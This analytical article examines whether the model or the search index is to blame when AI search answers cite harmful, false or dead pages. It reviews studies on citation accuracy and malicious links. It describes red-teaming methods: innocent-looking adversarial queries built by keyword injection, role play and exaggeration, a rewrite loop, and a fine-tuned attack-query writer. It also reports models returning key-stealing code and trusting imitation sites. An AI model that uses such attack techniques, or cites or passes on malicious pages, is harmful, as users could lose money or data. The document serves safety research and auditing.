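# Deciding whether the model or the search index is at fault when an AI answer cites a harmful or false source

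## How a language model with live search comes to cite a page

A search-augmented language model is a language model that searches the live web while it answers a question and cites pages it found. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all work this way when search is on. The citations let a reader check the answer, but some lead to malicious sites, unreliable pages or dead links. Others lead to reliable pages that do not support the sentence they are cited for.

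When an AI answer cites a harmful or false source, either the generating model or the index may be at fault. The generating model is the language model that writes the search queries, chooses among the results and writes the cited answer. The index is the search backend, which stores web pages and ranks them to decide which to return. Different companies often run the two, and they need different repairs. Removing a scam site from the index will not help a model that misreads good pages, and a model that reads pages well may still receive no good ones from the index.

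### From question to cited answer

Google's documentation for developers who use its Gemini models gives the example of a user who asks, "Who won the euro 2024?" The model determines that a search would help and generates the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". Google Search runs the query, and the model processes the results and writes a two-sentence answer. One sentence states that Spain beat England 2-1 in the final and links to Al Jazeera, and the other states that this was Spain's record fourth European title and links to UEFA, European football's governing body.

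The first thing that can go wrong is the model's decision whether to search. A model that skips the search answers from memory, which matters much more for a match played last night than for one played in 2024. If it adds a link anyway, the link comes from memory too. Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, put the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Some of this variation comes from the standing instructions that a company places in front of every conversation, but the model's own tendency counted for more when the team tested another OpenAI model, o4-mini. With the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini's searches fell from 634 to 478, which is still more than three times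 GPT-5.3-chat's number.

Next the model turns the question into search queries. In Google's example, the wording barely changes. It changes more in an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, where a question about the latest drugs against a cancer target called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reading the results, ChatGPT may send a narrower query. It can also use location and saved memories, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones even if the prompt didn't mention that. Queries also tend to be shorter than prompts. In conversations that users of four chatbots donated to Amani and colleagues, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. At this step, the model can cause an error by writing a bad query. If it drops the year from the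 football question, the index may return pages about another tournament even though it is working correctly.

The index returns a retrieved set, which is the pages or snippets the model receives for one question. The index may hold a page that is false, malicious or out of date, or it may rank a bad page above plenty of good ones. On some subjects reliable pages are so scarce that a search returns mostly poor ones, which researchers call a data void. Retrieved sets are short, so one bad page near the top makes up a fair share of what the model reads. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 14 addresses per query and DeepSeek's about 5.

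Amani and colleagues also found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results on ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's. They attribute this to the search engines. That is probably right for a complete absence, but smaller differences could come from the queries, since each engine received them from a different model.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the reranker, a component that often sits between the stored pages and the model and scores the candidate pages again for relevance and credibility. It acts before the generating model reads anything, so it counts as part of the index. Other filters count as part of the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude can write and run code that filters the search results before they reach its context window, the text it can read while answering. If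 that code removes the only good page, the index is not at fault.

The model then cites only a few of the remaining pages. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT gathered about 43 addresses per prompt and cited about 4. The model can choose badly even when good pages were retrieved, for example by citing a betting site's summary of a match when it also had UEFA's own report. On average, though, it seems to choose the better pages. Amani and colleagues found that cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the retrieved pages as a whole, and they read this as a preference for authority. But their ranking, the Tranco list, measures popularity, and it is a weak stand-in for authority because sites like Reddit rank high on it.

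When the model then writes its answer, it can misread a page or attach the wrong link to a correct sentence. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used an automated judge, which agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, to look for support. For 30% to 46% of all claims, the citation directly after the claim supported it. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had their support in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. More than 15% had no support in anything retrieved. Claims in either of these groups may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them by clicking the link beside them. The model can also invent a link, giving an address that never led anywhere.

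Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, whose CREST-Search system writes queries meant to draw out harmful citations, compress the whole path into two lines:

R(q) → D = {d₁, d₂, …, dₖ}

M(q, D) → r

Here q is the user's question, R the retrieval, D the retrieved set of k pages or snippets, M the language model and r the answer with its references. The notation is handy, and it suggests a clean division of blame, with R answering for whatever is in D and M for whatever is in r. But the same q stands in both lines, and in practice the index often never receives the user's question. It receives a query q′ that the model wrote from the question and the surrounding conversation c. A fuller version would run:

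M(q, c) → q′

R(q′) → D

M(q, c, D) → r

When the model searches several times, each D also influences the next q′. The retrieved set depends on the model as well as the index, so a bad page in D is not by itself evidence against the index. The two-line version also treats D as an unordered set, which leaves out the ranking, and it doesn't include the decision not to search.

### Kinds of bad citation

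Ou and colleagues sort the dangers of such systems into three categories, which they take from Luo and colleagues (2025). Response risk means that the answer text contains harmful content. Citation risk means that a cited page does, whether or not the answer text does. Combined risk means that both do. A safety test that checks only the answer text will pass a polite and accurate paragraph that links to a malicious site. The categories describe where the harm appears but don't explain how it got there.

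Harm is also only one of the ways in which a citation can be bad. The football answer could fail in at least four.

| Kind of bad citation | In the Euro 2024 answer | Where the fault can lie |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful page | The link opens a fake ticket shop that steals card details | The query, the stored page, the ranking, or the model's choice |
| Unreliable page | The link opens a blog that guesses at past winners | The same four places |
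| Real page that does not support the sentence | The UEFA page exists but never mentions a fourth title | The model's reading or its placing of the link; sometimes a page that changed after the index stored it |
| Page that does not exist | The link gives an address on UEFA's site where there is no page | The model's invention, or an index that still lists a deleted page |

Citing an unreliable page is a suitability failure when that kind of page isn't credible enough for the subject. A personal blog may be an adequate source for a football score, but not for a drug dose. A fidelity failure occurs when the sentence carrying the citation misstates the page's content, which can happen even when the page is reliable.

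An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who holds an office today and is given a passage naming the previous holder. A model that copies that name will answer incorrectly. A check that compares the answer with the page will find no error, because the fault lies in an outdated page or in whatever kept the model from seeing a newer one.

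A dead link is not enough to show that the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) sorts dead links by whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, ever stored a copy of the page. A link with an archived copy is classed as stale, because the page once existed, and it probably came from an outdated index. A link with no archived copy is classed as hallucinated. Amani and colleagues applied the same classes and found that only 1–2% of citations were hallucinated links, but the search engine itself had returned some of those addresses, so the generating model is unlikely to have invented them. A real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also be classed as hallucinated. Even a "hallucinated" link therefore has to be checked against the retrieved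 set before anyone blames the model.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for this citation?" can be a question about cause, about prevention or about law, and the answers need not agree.

The natural way to find out whether the model or the index caused a failure is a swap test, which changes only one of them and measures how the failure rate changes. Sometimes both are causes. Suppose the index ranks a scam site fourth among ten pages and the model cites it. Either a cleaner index or a more careful model would have prevented the citation, and more evidence about that case will not show that only one of them was the cause.

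The party that could most easily have prevented a failure may not be the one that caused it, as dead links show. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models call it while they answered. The share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker catches stale links as readily as invented ones, so whoever assembles the answer can easily prevent a failure that the index caused. The model still has to use the tool sensibly. In an early trial, the much smaller gpt-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds.

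The developer of an app that uses the model may be able to prevent bad citations with less effort than the model's maker or the index's operator. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to as many as 100 approved domains, and its sample code restricts a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide to sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. For a medical app, this takes a few lines of code, though it also excludes every good page on other sites. Users can also check citations themselves. OpenAI tells them that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and that they should open the source to see whether it supports the answer. This takes one reader a minute, but over millions of answers it probably takes more time than any other check. It is also a bad way to check malicious pages, because opening the link can itself cause harm.

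In law, the question of fault is which person or company is responsible for the harm. People and companies do not correspond neatly to the system's components. A court could in principle hold a company responsible for an answer it published without deciding whether the error was in the query, the ranking or the model's reading of the page.

### What an outsider can see

An ordinary user sees the question, the answer and the links. The tester in the study by Ou and colleagues sees the same, because the study assumes no access to the retrieval mechanism or the safety filters, as is the case for most outside auditors. Neither can see the query q′ or most of D on the path from q to r. Huang points out that a failure in seeking evidence, trusting a source or using a passage can produce the same wrong answer. To tell these failures apart, Huang suggests supplying a verified passage directly, replacing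 it with a plausible false one, or moving it within the prompt. All of these require control over what the model reads, which the user of a finished product doesn't have.

Developers who pay for access see more of the search, though how much depends on the company. Anthropic returns the query and the address, title and age of each result, but encrypts the page contents except for short quoted extracts. OpenAI offers what it describes as the complete list of addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, and "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. Google's sample response includes the query and the cited links, but has a block of search suggestions in place of the results.

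Even a log may be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of 10 pages and cited 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o search models logged a median of 2 and cited 2, which made the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to the pages cited. They also found that 7% of the citations in GPT-4o's answers were missing from its logs. Either the logs omitted pages that the model had read, or the model cited from memory and may have invented the source. OpenAI now provides a fuller list of sources, which partly addresses the problem, but outsiders can't verify that the list is complete. No log of this kind shows the good pages that the index held but failed to return, and that evidence is needed to show that the ranking was at fault.

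Ownership of the model and the index can make it harder to tell which is at fault. OpenAI says that ChatGPT for businesses and universities may send queries to Microsoft's Bing, in which case the model and at least part of the index belong to different companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplies models on its Bedrock service with results from an index that Amazon built and maintains. Google runs both Gemini and Google Search. When two companies are involved, each has a record of the queries and results they exchange, and a reason to dispute the other's account. An outsider may also be able to buy access to the index separately and connect a different model to it. When one company runs both parts, the company under examination holds the record and decides whether to publish it. Anyone can search Google for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", but nothing in the sample response would confirm that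 Gemini received the same results.

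## Adversarial queries written to draw harmful citations

A tester who sees only questions and cited answers can still measure how often the answers cite harmful pages. Ordinary questions would make this slow, because most of them lead to harmless pages. Ou and colleagues therefore built CREST-Search, which writes questions that look innocent but are meant to make a search-augmented model cite something harmful. Security researchers call this kind of deliberate attack red-teaming. An earlier version of the paper is Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), *CREST-Search*.

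CREST-Search drew a harmful answer, a harmful citation or both in 80.5% of its test cases. The true rate is probably lower, because the automated classifiers used to judge the pages make mistakes. The rate is for whole products, and the study's method can't separate the model's share of the failures from the index's.

### Three ways to write the query

Each query follows one of three strategies. One of them, keyword injection, adds words typical of a certain kind of harmful page to an otherwise ordinary request. It probably affects mainly retrieval, because search engines match words as well as meaning. A few of these words can make the search return more pages that use them, provided the model keeps the words in its own search query.

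Exaggeration makes a query's wording more extreme than the request needs. This could help sensational pages rank, because their wording is similar, and a safety filter may misclassify the exaggeration as a figure of speech.

Role play gives the speaker a character or scene that seems to justify the request. Search engines make little use of that justification, so role play probably acts mostly on the model, by changing whether it refuses, whether it searches and what it searches for.

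The study did not test these mechanisms separately, and the strategies succeeded at similar rates overall: 81.6% for keyword injection, 80.8% for role play and 78.9% for exaggeration. The widest gap was in queries about harassment, where keyword injection succeeded in 87.1% of cases and exaggeration in 73.5%. Ou and colleagues suggest that role play is especially good at getting past safeguards, because it accounted for the most queries in their training data. But they also added more of the kinds of query that were scarce in that data, so the counts partly reflect their own choices.

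### The loop and the trained query writer

CREST-Search improves its queries by trial and error. A language model writes queries for a given harm category and strategy. The system sends each query to the product under test and judges the pages that the answer cites. If the query fails, a model uses that judgment to rewrite it and the system tries again, for up to ten rounds. For harassment, the success rate rose from 34.6% with one round to 73.8% with ten. Ten rounds cost $2.22 per 100 queries and took about 75 seconds per query.

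The researchers used this loop to collect training data. At this stage, GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries, working first from examples written by experts and then from queries that had worked. GPT-4o rewrote the weak ones, and the target was GPT-4o-search-preview, an OpenAI model with built-in search. The researchers then removed duplicates and failures, leaving 1,431 queries, each labelled with its harm category and strategy. They call this collection WebSearch-Harm.

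They then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training it further on the collection so that it would write similar queries. They chose a Google model because, by their account, OpenAI forbids fine-tuning on harmful data while Google allows it for security research.

### Results on four commercial models

The main test covered harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It used 100 queries for each pairing of harm and strategy, 1,500 in total, and the researchers ran each query three times. They tested GPT-4o-search-preview, the smaller GPT-4o-mini-search-preview, and the search versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the rates may not hold for those.

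For comparison, the researchers ran four older attack methods. They also tried a general model as the query writer, once with no examples (zero-shot) and once with a few successful queries to imitate (few-shot).

| Source of the queries | Cases with a detected risk | Queries that themselves looked toxic |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 5.2% | 87.9% |
| RED-EVAL | 5.7% | 49.9% |
| DangerousQA | 10.5% | 65.5% |
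| HarmBench | 11.6% | 53.8% |
| General model, zero-shot | 31.1% | 7.7% |
| General model, few-shot | 49.3% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned writer | 80.5% | 23.6% |

Comparing HarmBench's 11.6% with CREST-Search's 80.5% is not quite fair because the older methods were designed to make a model without search write something harmful. Many of their queries are openly offensive, so the products probably refused a good number of them, and a refusal usually cites nothing. The zero-shot writer is a fairer comparison because it had the same task as the fine-tuned one. Without any examples, it reached 31.1%, nearly three times HarmBench's rate. A tester who simply asks for innocent-looking queries can therefore find much more than the older methods do.

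The fine-tuned writer was also the cheapest of the three, at $1.50 per 100 queries against $4.10 for the zero-shot writer, but its queries were more repetitive. The researchers measured repetition with self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a set overlap. The fine-tuned queries scored 0.59 and the zero-shot ones 0.45. These scores contradict the paper's description of the fine-tuned queries as the most varied of the three. Similar queries probably lead to some of the same pages, so the 1,500 cases amount to fewer than 1,500 separate tests.

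Ou and colleagues report that 89.3% of the detected risks involved a cited page and that 74.7% involved only a cited page, with nothing wrong in the answer text. Since the overall risk rate was 80.5%, a harmless-looking answer linked to a page that the classifiers judged harmful in about 60 of every 100 cases.

### How many of the flags are false

All these rates depend on two classifiers, OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the first as based on GPT-4o and able to check both text and images. For Llama Guard 3, the researchers cite Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*. A case counts as a detected risk if either classifier flags the answer or a cited page.

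Counting a flag from either classifier catches more harmful pages, but it also lets in the mistakes of both. Suppose each check has a probability p of flagging harmless text, and the system makes n independent checks. The probability of at least one false flag is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two classifiers checking an answer that cites eight pages make 16 checks. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages, the probability that an answer citing only harmless pages passes every check is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, so the test would count about 56% of such answers as harmful.

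The table shows that the number of pages matters a great deal. Its last column is for Llama Guard alone, using the 8.4% false-positive rate that Fedorov and colleagues measured for English on Meta's own test set.

| Harmless pages cited | Two classifiers, 5% each (assumed) | Llama Guard alone, 8.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 56.0% | 50.4% |

Eight pages is probably too many for the OpenAI models in this study, since GPT-4o search models cited a median of two in the logs that Strauss and colleagues examined. The checks also aren't really independent, because a page that confuses one classifier will often confuse the other, and pages found for the same question tend to resemble each other. If the two classifiers always made the same mistakes, the eight-page figure would fall from 56% to 34%.

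But 5% may be too low for web pages on painful subjects. Llama Guard learned from conversations between people and AI systems, and a web page is usually much longer than a chat message. Llama Guard's error rate also varies widely with the text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) recorded an average false-positive rate of 59.1% on conversations built around the EU's AI Act for Llama Guard 3 (1B), a larger model that Meta built from the same base model as the compact version. Those conversations were very different from web pages, so 59.1% is no better an estimate for CREST-Search than 8.4%.

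In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a study of web pages, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) argue that moderation tools meant for single sentences handle long pages badly and may flag an article about suicide prevention because it contains words like "self-harm". They ran Llama Guard 3 on a public test set from OpenAI with 522 harmful and 1,158 harmless texts. Only 56% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Since it found 81% of the harmful texts, it must have wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the harmless ones. Those texts were short, but false flags can be more likely on a long page. If a tester has to cut the page into pieces to fit the classifier, each piece adds a check and increases n.

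Mendu and colleagues distinguish toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss it. They classed 10.6% of pages in FineWeb, a large collection of quality-filtered web text, as topical and 3.9% as toxic. A search engine that favors reputable sites probably also returns more topical pages than toxic ones. Suppose a self-harm query from the CREST-Search study leads the model to cite a clinic's advice page for worried parents. If a classifier flags that page, the study counts the attack as a success, even though the page is about the best the model could have cited.

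Some of these pages would count as harmful even if the classifier made no errors. The study's definition of violence includes content that depicts death or severe injury, so it covers a newspaper's report of a murder. Its other definitions are close to OpenAI's. It defines harassment, for example, as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language", the same wording as in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*. These definitions suit the classifier but may not match what a reader would call a harmful citation.

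The study's results limit how common false flags could have been. The zero-shot queries produced a detected risk in 31.1% of cases, so harmless answers to them can't have been flagged anywhere near 56% of the time. Even if every one of those detections was false, p would be about 2.3% with 16 checks per answer, or 8.9% with the four checks that two cited pages would need. This limit doesn't apply to the fine-tuned queries, which may lead to pages on more disturbing subjects, where p is higher. If the loop used the same classifiers to judge its attempts, it also favored queries that fool them, because each of a query's ten attempts was another chance for a false flag.

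The large share of citation-only risks is weak evidence that the danger lies in the cited pages. False flags alone would create much the same pattern, because an answer has one text and several citations. With the assumed 5% false-flag rate and eight harmless pages, about 84% of the falsely flagged cases would involve citations alone. The study found 74.7%. Its detections may still be correct, but the share is little help in judging whether they are.

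The researchers could have settled much of this by having people read a sample of the flagged pages and by running harmless questions on the same subjects through the same classifiers. The appendices describe the training data, harm categories and prompts, but report neither of these simple controls.

The queries very likely do bring up harmful pages, but how often is uncertain. The detection rate for sexual content, the highest at 85.8%, is probably the most trustworthy because such pages are easier to recognize. When Mendu and colleagues trained their own classifier, it scored 0.91 on sexual content and 0.51 on hate and violence, on a scale where 1 means no missed pages and no false alarms. The study's rates of 75.4% for hate and 80.9% for violence are therefore more doubtful.

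None of the five categories covers scams, malware or false information, so a fake ticket shop with polite text would probably pass both classifiers. Detecting such sites requires different tests, such as those Luo, Peng and colleagues use in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*.

### Why the study cannot assign blame

Even if every flag were correct, it would be unclear whether the model or the index had failed, because the researchers recorded the query and the answer but not the sources the search retrieved.

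When an AI answer to a keyword-injection query cites a page promoting violence, the study would record the same result for several different causes. The index may have returned ten bad pages, leaving the model no good one to cite. It may have returned nine good pages and one bad one, and the model picked the bad one. Or the model may have dropped the ordinary part of the request and searched only for the loaded terms, so the index returned pages that matched that search.

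The researchers also didn't put the queries into a plain search engine, which would have been an easy way to show whether the products do worse than the search pages people already use. If Google's ordinary results for a query include the same violent page near the top, then most of the problem was there before any language model took part. If they don't, the model's rewritten query or its choice of pages is the more likely cause, although Gemini may not receive the same results as a person using Google.

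A plain search would also have helped explain how the strategies work. If keyword injection works through retrieval, it should bring up bad pages in a plain search engine. If role play works by getting past the model's refusals, removing the role should change the plain search results only a little but the model's answers a lot.

Comparing the four products does not separate the model's effect from the index's, because switching from GPT to Gemini changes both. The Gemini models produced more detected risks on average than the GPT models. Ou and colleagues suggest that Google Search is part of the reason, because a powerful search engine finds more harmful pages along with everything else. This is possible, but Gemini may also write different searches or choose pages less carefully. In addition, a Gemini model wrote the attacking queries, and it could have favored wording that works well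 on other Gemini models.

Gemini may simply cite more pages. If each cited page has a 10% chance of being flagged, an answer with four citations has a 34% chance of at least one flag, and an answer with ten has a 65% chance. A product that cites ten pages per answer would look almost twice as dangerous as one that cites four, even if its pages were no worse. A rate per cited page would remove this problem, but the study's main measure is a rate per query.

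Comparing two models from the same company comes closer to a swap test. The two Gemini models probably use the same index, as do the two GPT models, so a difference within either pair would suggest that the model is the cause. Even then, each model writes its own searches and may receive different pages. To compare only how models choose and use pages, a tester has to control the search results, for example by planting them in a sandbox as *SafeSearch* does.

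### The two proposed repairs

Ou and colleagues propose two repairs but don't test either. One is to screen each address and the content of its page before the answer cites it. This repairs the step at which the product chooses and publishes its citations. The harmful page stays in the index, so another product that uses the index may still receive it. Screening out bad pages before they reach the model would repair the retrieval side instead.

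The researchers warn that screening will slow the answer, since the system has to read every page before the user sees anything. Screening would also remove some harmless pages by mistake. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless pages, the screen would remove about one in ten. On a question about self-harm, those might include the prevention pages the user most needs.

The other repair is to train the generating model on queries like those from CREST-Search. This could teach the model to refuse some requests, search with safer words or choose better pages, but it would not change how the search index ranks pages. Because the queries are designed to look harmless, a model that learns to refuse them may also refuse people who ask similar questions for ordinary reasons. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

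Even a successful fix wouldn't show whether the index or the model was at fault, because a filter would block a bad page both when the index had ranked it first and when the model had chosen it from tenth place.

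## Malicious websites cited by commercial AI search engines

Luo and colleagues looked for links to scams, malware and other malicious sites in the answers of seven commercial products: ChatGPT Search, Grok, Perplexity Pro, Microsoft's Copilot, the writing assistant TextCortex and the Chinese chatbots Doubao and Kimi. When asked harmless-looking questions in an early round of tests, these products cited a malicious site without warning 24% of the time. The questions covered subjects where scammers were already active, so the rate for everyday searches is probably much lower.

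### From a list of bad sites to ordinary questions

The researchers started with malicious addresses from PhishTank, a public list where volunteers report phishing sites, and from the security companies ThreatBook and LevelBlue. A phishing site imitates a trusted one to steal passwords or money. The researchers gave each address a short list of keywords describing its page, then drew 100 of these lists at random. For a site imitating a cryptocurrency service, the keywords might be the service's name and some ordinary features of its website.

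The testers used each list as one query, and GPT-4o rewrote it as a second query, a question that people might type into a search engine. Neither query included the malicious address. A third kind of query contained malicious addresses that the same product had returned earlier.

People judged the links with help from several threat-detection services. If two testers could not settle whether a site was malicious, they counted it as harmless, so the study probably missed some malicious sites. They finished within five days because phishing sites disappear quickly.

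Luo and colleagues distinguish three levels of risk. In a main risk, the answer cites a malicious site without a warning. In a warning risk, the answer cites the site but also cautions the user or points to the legitimate site. In a source risk, the site appears only in the longer list of sources beside the answer, where fewer users will click on it.

| Product | Keywords: main risk | Question: main risk | Question: any risk | Pasted address: main risk |
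|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12% | 5% | 40% | 38% |
| Grok | 41% | 44% | 64% | 76% |
| Perplexity Pro | 26% | 18% | 41% | 80% |
| TextCortex | 34% | 29% | 44% | 82% |
| Copilot (no separate source list) | 14% | 11% | 17% | 81% |
| Doubao | 10% | 18% | 41% | 69% |
| Kimi | 32% | 40% | 60% | 86% |

Questions were only slightly safer than keywords overall, with 165 main risks in 700 answers compared with 169 for keywords. They were safer on ChatGPT and Perplexity but riskier on Doubao and Kimi. Doubao and Kimi, both Chinese products, refused some keywords related to gambling or pornography but answered when the same words appeared in a polite English question.

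These rates were probably out of date by the time the study was published. When the researchers later collected every main-risk answer to a keyword list or a question to test their defence, they found only 46. If that round also used 1,400 queries, the rate fell from 24% to about 3%. The researchers had emailed the companies about the problem in the meantime, so fixes may explain much of the drop. Some of the malicious sites may also have gone offline.

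### What the source lists reveal

The source lists partly show what the index supplied. For each keyword query, ChatGPT listed about 15 URLs, of which three on average were malicious. Grok listed 25, of which between three and four were malicious. On these subjects, the search was returning many malicious pages before the model chose any.

ChatGPT's answers cited only 13.2% of the malicious addresses in its lists, while Perplexity's cited or warned about 70.7%. Luo and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT filters harmful pages well, but it may simply cite few pages of any kind. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues later collected, ChatGPT cited only about 9% of all the addresses it gathered. To show that a model avoids malicious pages, a tester has to check whether it cites a smaller share of the malicious pages it gathers than of the harmless ones.

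The results for pasted addresses are better evidence about the model, because the user supplies the address and search ranking plays little part. The product only has to decide whether to open the page and what to tell the user. Six of the seven products cited most of the addresses they were given without a warning, and the fault there lies with the model or the safety checks around it. Each product received a different set of addresses, so small differences between products mean little.

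### Fake sites built for the test

The researchers also built fake websites about invented subjects, with a notice on each page that it was a test. One site described a cryptocurrency platform and offered sample code that would have sent a user's private key to the site's owner. The researchers asked Perplexity about the platform using eight language models, and all eight returned the code without a warning.

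In the other experiment, they published a site on an invented subject and, three weeks later, an imitation whose text said it was the official site and the original was untrustworthy. All eight models treated the imitation's claims as true and warned users about the original.

Changing the model while keeping Perplexity's search is close to a swap test. The failure stayed the same, so the index could be at fault. Six of the models used only the imitation's content, and the search may never have given them the original. Their warnings don't show that they had read the original, because they could have taken them from the imitation. But GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 used content from both sites and still accepted the imitation as official. The models seem to share a tendency to accept what a site claims about itself, whatever part the index played. The invented subjects were also data voids, with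 no independent page to contradict the imitation, so the models might do better with a well-known bank.

### Comparison with ordinary search

Luo and colleagues compared the AI products with traditional search engines, which the CREST-Search study did not do, and they report that the AI products were safer. This implies that malicious pages ranked in ordinary search too, and that the AI products kept some of them out. However, their conference slides date this advantage to after they contacted the companies, so it may not have existed before.

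Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found no such advantage. They put 55,936 queries, mostly on topics trending in the summer of 2025, to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. They then checked the domains with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security tools. The AI engines did no better on safety, even though they averaged 4.3 links per answer against 10.3 for the traditional engines and so had fewer chances to include a bad one. The result may differ from the earlier study's because the companies' fixes covered the scam-prone subjects in that study but made little difference to sport and entertainment.

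Neither comparison isolates the index, because AI products find different pages than a person would. Only 38% of the domains in Zhang and colleagues' data appeared in both kinds of search, and 37% appeared only in the AI results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared three Google services (Search, AI Overviews and Gemini) on 14,212 queries and found that they cited substantially different sources.

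So a scam page missing from Google's ordinary results may still have come from Google's index, through a query the model reworded. Running the model's own query through plain search is a fairer check. It also helps to repeat the AI search several times, because the same study found that its sources change more from run to run than those of ordinary search.

### A detector that reads the page

The defence that Luo and colleagues propose is an AI agent that checks an answer after the product has written it. The agent uses GPT-4.1 to look for signs of fraud or other harm in the text and add warnings. It then runs a detector on each link. The researchers tried three:

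- XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scores 15 features of a site, such as the length of its address, a dash in its name and the age of its domain.
- PhishLLM uses a language model to work out which brand a page claims to represent, whether the address belongs to that brand and whether the page asks for login details.
- HtmlLLM gives GPT-4.1 the address and the page's code. Its instructions tell the model to look for misspelled brand names, login forms that send data elsewhere and downloads from unofficial sites.

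The researchers tested the detectors on 204 links and the whole agent on the 46 main-risk answers. They counted an answer as repaired if it now carried a warning.

| Detector | Malicious links caught (of 83) | Harmless links flagged (of 121) | Answers repaired (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the GPT-4.1 text check | – | – | 17 |
| PhishLLM | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| XGBoost | 83 | 83 | 46 |
| HtmlLLM | 67 | 13 | 36 |

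With XGBoost, the agent repaired every answer, but XGBoost also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless links. PhishLLM did badly, partly because nearly half of the malicious links weren't phishing. With PhishLLM, the agent repaired fewer answers than GPT-4.1 did alone, perhaps because PhishLLM marked malicious links as safe when GPT-4.1 would otherwise have flagged them.

HtmlLLM was the best compromise. It flagged 13 harmless links, or 10.7%, the same figure that the study's abstract gives for the loss of available information. The abstract calls this a minor cost, but 41% of the links in the test were malicious. Where malicious links are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false. If π is the share of links that are malicious, the share of HtmlLLM's flags that are correct is:

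0.807π / (0.807π + 0.107(1 − π))

This gives 84% for the test set. It falls to 40% if 8% of links are malicious, and to 7% if 1% are. In that last case, users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Why a blocklist is not enough

A blocklist takes less computation than a detector that reads pages, because the product only has to look up each address. The lookup is necessary because a language model can't reliably judge an address by itself. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) therefore adds outside checks to the prompt. It treats the 10,000 most popular domains as probably safe and gets a trust score for the others from ScamAdviser, a site that rates websites.

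Blocklists miss new sites, because somebody has to find a site before it can go on a list. A scammer who loses one domain can register another the same day. Lists also contain mistakes. Google invites people to report pages wrongly included on its phishing list and malware pages it has missed.

Hacked sites are harder to handle because most of their pages may be fine. Microsoft's *Protect yourself from malware and phishing* explains that Bing puts a warning on harmful pages but leaves them in its index, since they often belong to legitimate sites. The warning protects people who use Bing directly, but an AI product that gets its results from Bing has to receive the warning and act on it. If the warning is lost, the user gets a link without one even though the index correctly identified the danger. Using a list of popular domains to judge safety would make this worse, because a hacked popular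 site would count as safe.

Timing can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a model cites a new fake shop on Tuesday, a blocklist adds it on Wednesday and an auditor checks the link on Thursday. It will look as though the product failed to screen out a known scam, although the shop wasn't on the blocklist on Tuesday. To blame a missing blocklist check, the auditor needs the date the site was added to the list.

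### Scam links in 2026

AI answers still contained scam links in 2026, but none of the year's reports repeats the earlier test, so they can't show whether the problem has grown. In September, the brand-protection company Podqi tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with shopping questions about 151 brands. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These rates overstate the number of scams, because only 351 of the 718 domains that Podqi called risky were suspected fakes. The other 367 were dead addresses that somebody else might register later. Podqi also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells protection against such sites.

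Of the answers that cited a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop and only 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its cases, and these figures imply that Perplexity and Gemini warned in about 3% of theirs. Warnings don't come from the index, so this difference comes from the models or their safety checks. The difference in how often risky sites appeared could come from either the model or the index.

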